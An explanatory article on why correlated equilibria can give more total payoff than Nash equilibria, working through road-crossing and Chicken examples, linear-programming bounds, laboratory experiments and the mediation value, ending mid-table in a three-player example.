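# Why correlated equilibria can yield more total payoff than any Nash equilibrium, and how large the gap is in sequential games

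## Games, equilibria and total payoff

In game theory, a correlated equilibrium involves a trusted mediator who draws a joint plan at random from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player only that player's part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring this advice while the others follow it. Aumann (1974) introduced the idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. The name first appeared in a 1974 paper by Rosenthal, according to Forges and Ray (2024) in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*.

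In a Nash equilibrium, the older and better-known concept, players choose independently, without a mediator. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a game's best correlated equilibrium gives at least as much total payoff as its best Nash equilibrium, and in some games it gives more. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how large the difference can be, in which games it is zero, and how it changes in games played over many moves.

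### Strategies, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A finite game in strategic form consists of a set of players and, for each player, a finite set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Players choose without seeing one another's choices. In a game where everyone acts once, a strategy is an action. Below, s is a combination of strategies, sᵢ is player i's strategy in s, s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies in s, and uᵢ(s) is player i's payoff.

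*Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) uses a road crossing as an example. Two drivers arrive at the same moment, and each can stop or go. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "go". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as "go with probability 1/10", and players who mix randomise privately and independently of one another. Social welfare is the expected sum of all players' payoffs. At the crossing, it is 1 when exactly one driver goes, 0 when both stop and −200 when they crash. Adding payoffs assumes that one unit is worth the same to each player. Multiplying one driver's payoffs by ten would not change the game's equilibria, but it could change which equilibrium has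 the highest sum.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of mixed strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash defined it in 1950 and proved that every finite game has at least one. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as game theory's default solution concept.

The crossing has three Nash equilibria. In the two pure equilibria, one driver goes and the other stops; the driver who stops gets 0 and would get −100 by going. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers randomize. A driver will randomize only if both actions give the same expected payoff, and stopping always gives 0, so going must also give 0 on average. If the other driver stops with probability p, going gives p − 100(1 − p) on average, which equals 0 when p = 100/101. Each driver therefore stops about 99% of the time. Both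 stop in about 98% of cases, they crash in about one case in 10,000, and each has an expected payoff of 0. Social welfare is 1 in each pure equilibrium and 0 in the mixed one.

### Advice that each player wants to follow

Suppose a traffic light shows green to driver 1 and red to driver 2 half the time, and the reverse the other half. If both drivers obey it, exactly one goes each time without a crash, and each gets 1/2 on average. No pair of mixed strategies can produce this pattern, because each driver would have to go half the time, and since the two randomise independently, both would go at once in a quarter of cases.

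The drivers obey the light without enforcement. A driver who sees red knows the other has green and will go, so stopping yields 0 and going yields −100. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so going yields 1 and stopping yields 0.

The general definition turns this check into a formula. Let μ be a probability distribution over combinations of strategies, with μ(s) the probability that the mediator draws s. In the form used by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of strategies sᵢ and tᵢ,

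Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. In words: collect all the cases in which the mediator recommends sᵢ to player i, and weight each by its probability. Across those cases, playing sᵢ must pay at least as much as playing tᵢ would, given that everyone else obeys. Dividing the sum by the total probability of hearing "sᵢ" turns it into the player's expected gain from obeying, conditional on having heard that recommendation. Each such inequality is an incentive constraint. For a driver with a green light the sum is ½ · (1 − 0) = ½, and for a driver with a red light it is ½ · (0 + 100) = 50, so both constraints hold.

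Some plans with high total payoffs fail the test. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who defects alone would give each player 3 on average, three times what they get in the only Nash equilibrium, where both defect. But the player told to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting. The sum is ½ · (0 − 1) = −½, so the plan is not a correlated equilibrium. A mediator could triple the players' total by enforcing the plan, but cannot improve on mutual defection by only recommending actions, because defecting gives each player more whatever the other does.

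In Aumann's original version, the players observe outside events, which may be correlated with one another, and act on what they see, without receiving recommendations. Forges and Ray explain why the version with recommendations gives the same equilibrium distributions of actions. A mediator can draw actions from the distribution that the players' observations and strategies would produce, and tell each player only their own action. Each player then knows no more than before, so no new deviation becomes profitable. Aumann's 1987 paper also gives a reason to expect correlated equilibria without a mediator. If the players share the same prior probabilities, including those about one another's choices, and each always maximises expected payoff given their own information, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

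Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker concept, in which each player must decide before hearing the recommendation whether to obey it or play some fixed action instead. It requires only that no fixed action give a player a higher average payoff than obeying. Every correlated equilibrium meets this condition, but some coarse correlated equilibria are not correlated equilibria. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a mediator who always recommends the same sign to both players, each sign a third of the time. Committing in advance to obey does as well on average as any fixed action, but a player who has just heard "rock" would rather play paper.

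### Why one set is convex and the other is not

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are statistically independent. Hearing "go" then gives a player no information about what the other player heard, so each player faces the same odds after the recommendation as before it. Every action that a player uses in a Nash equilibrium is already a best response to those odds, so all the incentive constraints hold. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Nash equilibrium, as Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) note in *Extreme Equilibria*. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite game also has a correlated equilibrium.

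The two sets nevertheless look very different, and the crossing is small enough to show how. Write a for the probability that both drivers stop, b for the probability that only driver 2 goes, c for the probability that only driver 1 goes, and d for the probability that both go. The four incentive constraints reduce to:

- 100b ≥ a, for driver 1 on hearing "stop"
- c ≥ 100d, for driver 1 on hearing "go"
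- 100c ≥ a, for driver 2 on hearing "stop"
- b ≥ 100d, for driver 2 on hearing "go"

Any four non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and satisfy these inequalities form a correlated equilibrium. Each inequality is linear in the probabilities, because the payoffs are fixed coefficients and the probabilities are never multiplied together. Any weighted average of two correlated equilibria therefore satisfies the same inequalities, which makes the set of correlated equilibria convex. More precisely, the set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Social welfare is also linear in the probabilities, so finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest social welfare is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

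Independence adds a nonlinear condition. For two players with two actions each, it is ad = bc, which describes a curved surface. The Nash equilibria are the points where this surface meets the polytope, and the crossing game has only three. The average of two Nash equilibria is generally not on this surface. For example, the traffic light is the midpoint between the two pure equilibria, with b = c = ½ and a = d = 0, so ad is 0 while bc is ¼. Averaging each driver's strategies separately doesn't give a Nash equilibrium either. Each driver would then go half the time, so going would have an expected payoff of ½ − 50 = −49.5, and both would rather stop.

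Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception because their Nash equilibria form a convex set. *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024) presents a different two-player game, by Kohlberg and Mertens, with three actions per player and a set of Nash equilibria that has a hole in it. With three players, the set can have almost any structure. Datta proved that for any system of real polynomial equations, there is a three-player game whose set of Nash equilibria has the same structure as the system's solution set.

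### Games played as a tree

Many games have an order of play. A game tree represents this order, which a table omits. Each node is a position at which one player moves, each branch is an available action, and each endpoint gives a payoff for every player.

The crossing can be drawn as a tree with three decision nodes. Driver 1 moves first, at node A, where stopping leads to node B and going leads to node C. Driver 2 then chooses whether to stop or go. If a building hides driver 1 from driver 2, B and C form one information set, a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, so driver 2 must behave the same way at both. The tree then describes the same game as the table above. If the building is removed, B and C become separate information sets, and driver 2 can react to what driver 1 did.

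In a game tree, a pure strategy is a complete plan that gives one instruction for each of the player's information sets. Driver 2 has two plans with the building in place and four without it, including "go if the other stops, stop if the other goes". A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 plans. Listing every plan as a row or column turns any finite tree into a game in strategic form, to which the definitions of Nash and correlated equilibrium apply unchanged. In a correlated equilibrium of that game, the mediator gives each player a whole plan before play starts. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defines a version in which players learn each recommended move only when they reach the information set where it applies.

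Trees can also contain chance moves, where no player chooses and each branch has a fixed, known probability. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates them with Kuhn poker, a toy card game played with one jack, one queen and one king. The tree starts with a chance move that deals one card to each of two players, and each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two deals lead to positions in the same information set.

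Most work on game trees assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets their own past actions or anything they once knew. Formally, the paths to any two nodes in a player's information set must contain the same sequence of that player's earlier actions. The three-node tree satisfies this condition because driver 2 has no earlier actions to forget. The tree would violate it if driver 1 also moved at B and C and could not tell them apart, because driver 1 would have forgotten whether they had just stopped or gone.

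### Where the extra payoff could come from

The traffic light makes the crossing fair but does not raise the total payoff. Social welfare under the light is 1, the same as in either pure Nash equilibrium, and no outcome of that game has a higher sum. More generally, a lottery among Nash equilibria cannot have a higher expected total than the best of them, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Other correlated equilibria can do better. In the variant of Aumann's 1974 example that Ashlagi and colleagues analyse, the best correlated equilibrium has a social welfare of 20/3, while the best Nash equilibrium has 6. The mediator achieves this gain without adding money or having any power to punish the players.

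## How private recommendations avoid mutual destruction in a one-shot game

Chicken is a game in which two drivers head straight towards each other. Each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets the highest individual payoff, but if both dare, they crash. The variant of Aumann's example that Ashlagi and colleagues analyse has this form, with the following payoffs:

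| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Driver 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Social welfare is highest, at 8, when both drivers swerve. That outcome is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 5 instead of 4 by daring. A driver whose opponent dares gets 1 by swerving and 0 by daring. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, in which exactly one driver dares, and each has a welfare of 6.

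The game also has a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each driver swerves half the time. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving gives 4q + (1 − q) on average and daring gives 5q. These are equal when q = 1/2. All four outcomes, including the crash, then have probability 1/4, so each driver gets 2.5 on average and welfare is 5.

In this game, unlike at the road crossing, independent drivers cannot sustain the outcome with the highest total payoff. A mediator can recommend that outcome some of the time, but cannot sustain it all the time.

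### A lottery without a crash

Suppose a mediator has three cards, marked "both swerve", "only driver 1 dares" and "only driver 2 dares". The mediator draws one at random and privately tells each driver only that driver's own action. Both drivers know which cards are in the pack. The four incentive constraints compare the following payoffs, assuming that the other driver obeys:

| Driver | Hears | The other driver heard | Obeying gives | Disobeying gives |
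|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "dare" | "swerve" | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | "swerve" | "swerve" or "dare", equally likely | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 |
| 2 | "dare" | "swerve" | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | "swerve" | "swerve" or "dare", equally likely | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 |

Neither driver can gain by disobeying, so the lottery is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver hears "dare" a third of the time and "swerve" two thirds of the time, which gives an average payoff of ⅓ · 5 + ⅔ · 2.5 = 10/3. Social welfare is 20/3, or about 6.67.

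A driver told to swerve faces the same odds as a driver in the mixed Nash equilibrium, because the other driver dares with probability 1/2 in both cases. Either action then gives 2.5 on average. The extra payoff comes entirely from the cases in which a driver dares. In the mixed equilibrium, half of all dares end in a crash, so daring gives 2.5 on average. With the mediator, a driver told to dare gets 5 because the other driver swerves.

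The lottery works because a driver who hears "swerve" does not know whether the other has heard "dare", and the risk of a crash is enough to deter them from daring. When both have heard "swerve", both hold back, even though either one could have dared alone without crashing, and the pair collects the total of 8. Independent drivers can create the same deterrent only by daring half the time, regardless of what the other does, so they sometimes crash.

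Removing the crash outcome from the mixed equilibrium and raising the probability of each of the other three outcomes from 1/4 to 1/3 gives the mediator's lottery. Drivers told to swerve have as much reason to do so as before, because the relative odds of the two outcomes in which they swerve have not changed. Rudov and colleagues make the same kind of improvement in a version where two swerving drivers get 3 each. Making a crash less likely raises the total payoff from 4 in the mixed equilibrium to as much as 16/3, compared with 5 in the pure equilibria.

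Aumann's original game, as Forges and Ray set it out, was slightly larger, with three actions for each player. Two of them formed a game of Chicken, and the third removed the equilibria in which only one player dares. The best Nash equilibrium gave each player a payoff of 14/3. Aumann added a device that chose A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learned only whether it had chosen A, and player 2 learned only whether it had chosen C. Player 1 dared after A, player 2 dared after C, and otherwise they played the cooperative action. This gave each player a payoff of 5. The signals did not name actions, but as with the three cards, a cooperating player could not tell whether the other would dare.

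### Why no correlated equilibrium does better

Let w be the probability that both drivers swerve, x that only driver 1 dares, y that only driver 2 dares, and z that they crash. The best correlated equilibrium solves this linear program:

Maximise 8w + 6x + 6y + 0z, subject to

- y ≥ w, for driver 1 on hearing "swerve"
- x ≥ w, for driver 2 on hearing "swerve"
- x ≥ z, for driver 1 on hearing "dare"
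- y ≥ z, for driver 2 on hearing "dare"
- w + x + y + z = 1, with no probability below zero.

For example, the first constraint comes from comparing the probability-weighted payoff from obeying, 4w + y, with that from daring instead, 5w. The difference is y − w.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, welfare equals 6 + 2w − 6z, where w is the chance that both swerve and z is the chance of a crash. Because w cannot exceed x or y, it is at most 1/3. Welfare is therefore at most 6 + 2/3 = 20/3, which the three-card lottery achieves.

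Larger games rarely allow such a shortcut, but every linear program has a companion, called its dual, that can prove the same kind of limit. The dual assigns a multiplier of zero or more to each incentive constraint and looks for the lowest ceiling β on welfare. Write α₁, α₂, α₃ and α₄ for the multipliers, in the order of the list above. The dual, which Ashlagi and colleagues give in general form, becomes:

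Minimise β, subject to

- 8 − α₁ − α₂ ≤ β, for both swerving
- 6 + α₂ + α₃ ≤ β, for only driver 1 daring
- 6 + α₁ + α₄ ≤ β, for only driver 2 daring
- 0 − α₃ − α₄ ≤ β, for the crash
- α₁, α₂, α₃, α₄ ≥ 0.

Setting α₁ = α₂ = 2/3 and α₃ = α₄ = 0 makes the left-hand side 20/3 in each of the first three lines and 0 in the fourth, so β = 20/3 is a valid ceiling. To see why, take any correlated equilibrium. The quantities y − w and x − w are then at least zero, and adding two thirds of each to welfare cannot lower it:

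8w + 6x + 6y ≤ 8w + 6x + 6y + ⅔(y − w) + ⅔(x − w) = (20/3)(w + x + y) ≤ 20/3.

The multipliers also measure how much total payoff the pair would gain if each incentive constraint were loosened slightly. If driver 1 were willing to obey even when doing so lowered their average payoff by a small amount ε, the first constraint would become y ≥ w − ε, and the highest possible welfare would rise by 2ε/3. The constraints for a driver who hears "dare" have multipliers of zero because that driver already strictly prefers to obey, so loosening them would not raise welfare.

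The geometry of the game also confirms that 20/3 is the highest welfare a correlated equilibrium can reach. Ashlagi and colleagues use a result by Peeters and Potters, which implies that the polytope of correlated equilibria has five corners here, and a linear objective such as welfare always reaches its maximum at a corner. Three corners are the Nash equilibria, with welfares of 6, 6 and 5. The fourth is the three-card lottery, with 20/3. The fifth replaces the "both swerve" card with a "both dare" card, and its welfare is only 4. Drivers may have good reason to obey even this harmful mediator, because someone who hears "dare" thinks the other driver is equally likely to swerve or dare, and so has nothing to gain by swerving.

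Equal thirds are not always the best mixture. In 1987, Aumann used a version of Chicken in which two drivers who swerve get 6 each, a driver who dares alone gets 7 while the other gets 2, and both get 0 if they crash. Equal thirds give each driver 5 on average. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) shows that recommending that both swerve half the time, and that each dare alone a quarter of the time, gives each driver 5¼. When the other driver dares, swerving is now better than crashing by 2 instead of 1, so a smaller risk of meeting a driver who dares is enough to deter disobedience.

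Forges and Ray give a general formula for the best mixture of recommendations. Let t be what a driver gains by daring when the other swerves, and let s be what a driver saves by swerving when the other dares. If the total payoff is higher when both swerve than when only one does, then in the best mixture each driver is the only one told to dare with probability t/(s + 2t), and both are told to swerve the rest of the time. With payoffs of 4, 5, 1 and 0, t and s are both 1, so this probability is 1/3. In Aumann's 1987 version, t is 1 and s is 2, so it is 1/4.

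### Why the recommendations must be private

A public coin toss that decides who dares also prevents crashes, like the traffic light at the crossing. Each driver gets 3 on average, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. But welfare is 6, as in either pure equilibrium, and no public signal can raise it. Both drivers see the same signal, so any remaining randomness in their choices is independent. Each must still be doing the best they can against the other, so they must be playing a Nash equilibrium after every signal. The result is a lottery among Nash equilibria, none of which has welfare above 6.

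The three-card lottery would fail if both drivers could see the drawn card. On seeing "both swerve", each driver would know that the other was about to swerve and would want to dare. The lottery would fail even if only one driver saw the card, because that driver would dare whenever both recommendations were "swerve". The mediator would then have to remove that card, and welfare could not exceed 6.

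Even if the mediator hides the card, a player can infer too much about the other's recommendation from the odds. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested several recommendation plans in a game of Chicken where two drivers get 7 each if both swerve, 9 and 3 if only one dares, and 0 each if they crash. One plan recommended that both swerve 80% of the time and that each dare alone 10% of the time. If both players obeyed, they would average 6.8 each, more than the 6 3/7 that the best symmetric correlated equilibrium gives. But a player told to swerve can infer that there is only a 1/9 chance the other was told to dare. If the other obeys, swerving gives about 6.6 on average and daring gives 8, so the player gains by disobeying and the plan is not a correlated equilibrium.

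In the experiment, subjects followed this plan less often than they followed a public-style alternation between the two pure equilibria or a private lottery with equal thirds. They were also less likely to follow a correlated equilibrium that sometimes recommended a crash and paid each player only 4.8. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that subjects typically followed recommendations only when they came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria, though some disobeyed even then.

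Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared the two kinds of advice more directly. Players got 14 each if both swerved, 17 and 11 if only one dared, and 2 each if they crashed. With these payoffs, following either a public coin toss or a private lottery with equal thirds paid each player 14 on average. The private lottery lost its usual advantage in total payoff because the total was 28 whether one or both players swerved. Each device was tested on 48 subjects, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. They obeyed "swerve" 88% of the time when the advice was public and 75% when it was private, a statistically significant difference. They obeyed "dare" 69% and 65% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

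The incentives explain at least part of this result. A player who disobeyed a public recommendation to swerve was certain to crash and lost 9, while a player who disobeyed a private one lost only 3 on average, because the other player might also be swerving. Private recommendations work by leaving that possibility open, so they give players a weaker reason to obey. In the three-card lottery, a driver who hears "swerve" loses nothing on average by daring.

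A mediator can remove this indifference with only a small loss of welfare. Suppose the probability of "both swerve" falls from 1/3 to 0.32, and the probability of each outcome in which only one player dares rises to 0.34. Obeying "swerve" is then better than daring by about 0.03, and welfare falls from 6.67 to 6.64. A wider margin would reduce welfare further. People may also obey when they are indifferent. Duffy and Feltovich describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma in which players told to swerve were exactly indifferent, and subjects followed about 80% of all recommendations. They earned well above the mixed Nash equilibrium prediction, but less than they would have earned with full obedience.

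### What a worse crash does to the gap

To test whether a mediator becomes more valuable as the crash becomes more harmful, suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −L instead of 0, where L is zero or more, and the other payoffs stay the same. The results below come from direct calculation, not a published study. They apply to a single simultaneous choice. In a game tree, drivers may be able to react to each other, and drivers who meet repeatedly can take turns.

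The pure Nash equilibria are unaffected, because nobody crashes in them, and their welfare stays at 6. In the mixed equilibrium, a driver is indifferent when

4q + (1 − q) = 5q − L(1 − q),

where q is again the probability that the other swerves. This gives q = (1 + L)/(2 + L), so each driver dares with probability 1/(2 + L). Each gets 1 + 3q on average, and welfare is (10 + 8L)/(2 + L).

For the mediator, the constraints on hearing "swerve" become (1 + L)y ≥ w and (1 + L)x ≥ w. A worse crash loosens them, since a smaller chance of meeting a driver who dares is now enough to deter disobedience. The best plan still never recommends a crash. It recommends each lone dare with probability 1/(3 + L), and that both swerve with probability (1 + L)/(3 + L). Welfare is then

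6 + 2(1 + L)/(3 + L) = (20 + 8L)/(3 + L).

The dual again proves that this is the maximum. Setting the multiplier to 2/(3 + L) on each of the two "swerve" constraints and to zero on the others gives an upper bound on welfare of 8 − 4/(3 + L), which equals the claimed maximum.

| L | Pure Nash welfare | Mixed Nash welfare | Chance of a crash in mixed Nash | Best correlated welfare | Difference from best Nash | Ratio to best Nash |
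|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 25% | 6.67 | 0.67 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 11.1% | 7 | 1 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 4% | 7.33 | 0.53 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.7% | 7.69 | 0.19 | 1.03 |

The last column is the mediation value, the standard measure of how much a mediator helps. It rises until L = 1, then falls towards 1 as L grows. Up to L = 1, the best Nash equilibria are the pure ones, whose welfare stays at 6 while the welfare of the mediator's plan rises. Above L = 1, the mixed equilibrium has higher welfare than the pure ones, and its welfare approaches that of the mediator's plan because independent drivers also fear the crash and dare less often as it gets worse. The chance of a crash falls so quickly that the drivers' combined average loss from crashes eventually shrinks too, from 0.24 at L = 3 to 0.14 at L = 10.

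As L grows, both welfare figures approach 8, the total when both drivers always swerve. The mixed equilibrium falls short of 8 by 6/(2 + L), and the mediator's plan by 4/(3 + L). At L = 10, these shortfalls are 0.5 and about 0.31. The mediator's plan cuts the shortfall by more than a third, but both shortfalls are small compared with 8, so the ratio of the two totals is close to 1.

The mediator's advantage also depends on which Nash equilibrium is the benchmark. Against the mixed equilibrium, the advantage falls from the start, from a ratio of 4/3 at L = 0 to 7/6 at L = 1. The table shows an initial rise only because it uses the best Nash equilibrium, which for small L requires the drivers to have settled somehow on who will dare. Drivers who can't do this and randomise instead have most to gain from a mediator when the crash is mild.

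All of this assumes that independent drivers adjust to the danger as the equilibrium requires. If they dared half the time no matter how large the crash loss L was, their welfare would be 5 − L/2. At L = 10 it would be 0, while the mediator's plan would still give 7.69.

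## How the welfare gap is measured and how large it can be

The mediation value is one of several ratios that compare a game's equilibria with each other and with its best outcome. In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 5, 1 and 0, welfare is 4 in the worst correlated equilibrium, 5 in the worst Nash equilibrium, 6 in the best Nash equilibrium, 20/3 in the best correlated equilibrium and 8 in the best outcome. Each standard measure divides one of these figures by another:

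| Measure | Ratio | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation value | best correlated equilibrium ÷ best Nash equilibrium | 10/9 |
| Enforcement value | best outcome ÷ best correlated equilibrium | 6/5 |
| Price of stability | best outcome ÷ best Nash equilibrium | 4/3 |
| Price of anarchy | best outcome ÷ worst Nash equilibrium | 8/5 |
| Price of mediation | worst correlated equilibrium ÷ worst Nash equilibrium | 4/5 |

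Ashlagi and colleagues introduced the first two. The enforcement value measures what a group still loses because the mediator cannot give orders. Multiplying it by the mediation value cancels the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium and leaves the price of stability:

(20/3 ÷ 6) × (8 ÷ 20/3) = 10/9 × 6/5 = 4/3 = 8 ÷ 6.

The price of stability therefore combines the loss that advice can recover with the loss that only enforcement can recover. The prices of anarchy and stability can also be defined for correlated equilibria, and the enforcement value is the price of stability defined this way.

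The mediation value of a class of games is the smallest number that no game in the class has a mediation value above. The product rule holds for each game but can fail for a class, because the game with the highest mediation value may not have the highest enforcement value.

### Ratios, differences and the choice of zero

Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken does not change the equilibria, because each incentive constraint compares two payoffs to the same player and the added tens cancel. Welfare rises by 20 in every outcome, so the best Nash equilibrium yields 26 and the best correlated equilibrium yields 26⅔. The mediator still adds 2/3, but the mediation value falls from 10/9 to 40/39.

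Subtracting a constant from every payoff can make the ratio meaningless. If every payoff falls by 3, the best Nash equilibrium has a welfare of 0 and the ratio becomes infinite. If every payoff falls by 4, the best Nash total is −2 and the best correlated total is −4/3, so the ratio is 2/3, which is below 1 even though the mediator raised welfare. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore consider only games without negative payoffs. They set the mediation value to 1 if both totals are zero, and to infinity if only the Nash total is zero. Their restriction excludes some standard examples, including the version of the game Battleship that researchers use to study mediators in sequential games.

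The ratio of the two totals is informative when zero has a natural meaning, such as no goods delivered or no money earned, and it does not depend on the unit of payoff. The difference between the totals is the better measure when the zero point is arbitrary, when totals can be negative, or when the best Nash welfare is close to zero. But doubling every payoff doubles the difference, so it has no general limit unless payoffs are confined to a fixed range.

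The share of the shortfall that the mediator recovers does not depend on the zero point or unit used to measure payoffs. In Chicken, the best Nash equilibrium falls 2 points short of the best outcome, and the mediator recovers 2/3 of a point, or one third of the shortfall.

Researchers often describe games by costs, such as travel times, instead of payoffs. Players then want low numbers, so the ratios are inverted to stay at 1 or more. Converting payoffs into costs means subtracting each payoff from a constant, which moves the zero point, so bounds proved for costs do not carry over to payoffs. Ashlagi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game, given here with numbers filled in. Route f gives a payoff of 101.1 to a lone user and 1.1 each to two users, while route g always gives 1. Each player chooses f whatever the other does, for a total payoff of 2.2. If they split up, the total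 is 102.1, so the price of stability is about 46. Subtracting each payoff from 201.1 gives costs of 100 for a lone user of f, 200 each for two users of f, and 200.1 for any user of g. The players still share f, at a total cost of 400, while splitting up would cost 300.1, so the price of stability is now about 1.33.

### Two players with two actions: at most a third more

Ashlagi and colleagues proved that the mediation value of two-player games with two actions per player is 4/3. No such game exceeds 4/3, but some come arbitrarily close.

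The games that approach it are versions of Chicken. Two drivers who swerve get x − 1 each, a driver who dares alone gets x while the other gets 1, and a crash gives both 0. With x = 5, this is the game in the table above. The pure Nash equilibria have a welfare of x + 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time, and welfare is x. Ashlagi and colleagues show that if x is large enough for the mediator to help, the best correlated equilibrium is again the equal lottery over the three outcomes without a crash, whose welfare is 4x/3. The mediation value is then 4x/(3(x + 1)), which is 1.11 for x = 5, 1.22 for x = 11 and 1.32 for x = 99. When x is very large, welfare is about x if one driver dares and about 2x if both swerve, so the lottery averages about 4x/3.

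A gap can arise in a game of this size only if, like Chicken, it has exactly two pure Nash equilibria, in diagonally opposite cells, and one mixed equilibrium. The set of correlated equilibria then has two corners besides these three equilibria. Each comes from the mixed equilibrium by deleting one of the two outcomes that are not pure equilibria and scaling up the other three probabilities in proportion. If the deleted outcome had probability r, welfare rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r), and reaches that limit only if the deleted outcome has a total payoff of zero. When the mixed equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium, the deleted outcome that raises welfare has a probability of at most 1/4, so the factor is at most 4/3. When a pure equilibrium is the best, Ashlagi and colleagues reach the same limit by a longer calculation.

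The enforcement value has no such limit, even in games this small. In a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get x each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets x + 1 while the other player gets 0, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. So the mediation value is 1, and the enforcement value is x, which can be any number above 1.

### A third action removes the limit

If one of the two players has a third action, the mediation value has no upper limit. Ashlagi and colleagues prove this with a family of games, shown here with one of its three parameters fixed at 3. Here x is large and ε is small.

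| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | x, 1 − ε | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0, 3 − ε | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

The top-left cell holds a jackpot of x for player 1. To reach it, player 2 must choose left. If player 1 chooses top with probability p, player 2's expected payoffs are:

- left: p + 3(1 − p) − ε
- middle: p + 2(1 − p)
- right: 3(1 − p)

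Left beats middle only if p is below 1 − ε, and it beats right only if p is above ε. Player 2 therefore wants to choose left only when at least slightly unsure about player 1.

Independent players cannot maintain that uncertainty while player 2 often chooses left. If player 2 chooses left with probability above 1/(1 + x) and right otherwise, player 1 strictly prefers top, and player 2 then switches to middle. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, top-middle and bottom-right, each with welfare 4. It also has one mixed equilibrium, with welfare slightly below 4, in which player 1 chooses top with probability ε and player 2 chooses left with probability 1/(1 + x) and right otherwise. With x = 100 and ε = 0.001, the jackpot occurs in this mixed equilibrium about once in 100,000 plays.

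A mediator can recommend it most of the time. Ashlagi and colleagues use a lottery over all six outcomes, but direct calculation shows that three are enough:

| Recommendation | Probability | With x = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| top, left | (1 − ε)/(1 + εx) | 90.8% |
| bottom, left | ε/(1 + εx) | 0.09% |
| bottom, right | εx/(1 + εx) | 9.1% |

With these numbers, the incentive constraints hold as follows:

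- Player 1, on hearing "top", knows that player 2 will choose left, so obeying pays 100 and disobeying pays 0.
- Player 1, on hearing "bottom", thinks right is 100 times as likely as left. Both actions then pay 100/101 on average.
- Player 2, on hearing "right", knows that player 1 will choose bottom, so obeying pays 3, more than either alternative.
- Player 2, on hearing "left", expects top with probability 0.999. Left and middle both pay 1.001 on average, and right pays 0.003.

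Welfare is 92.1, about 23 times that of the best Nash equilibrium. Player 2 is willing to choose left because player 1 occasionally chooses bottom at the same time. Player 1 is willing to choose bottom because it cannot tell the rare bottom-left cases from the far more common bottom-right ones. If x grows and ε shrinks so fast that εx tends to zero, welfare with the mediator approaches the whole jackpot, while the best Nash welfare stays at 4.

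The result does not depend on huge payoffs, because dividing every payoff by x puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing the ratio. The difference is also large on that scale, since the mediator raises welfare from 0.04 to 0.92 in the numerical example. Ashlagi and colleagues extend the result to larger two-player games by adding actions that give every player a payoff of zero, which leaves the mediation value unchanged.

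### A third player can make the ratio infinite

In the family above, every single game has a finite mediation value. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that this is always so with two players: if every Nash equilibrium has a welfare of zero and no payoff is negative, then every payoff in the game is zero. With three players, a game can contain large payoffs and still have no Nash equilibrium that gives anyone anything. Their example gives each player two actions:

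| | b₁ and c₁ | b₂ and c₁ | b₁ and c₂ | b₂ and c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **a₂** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

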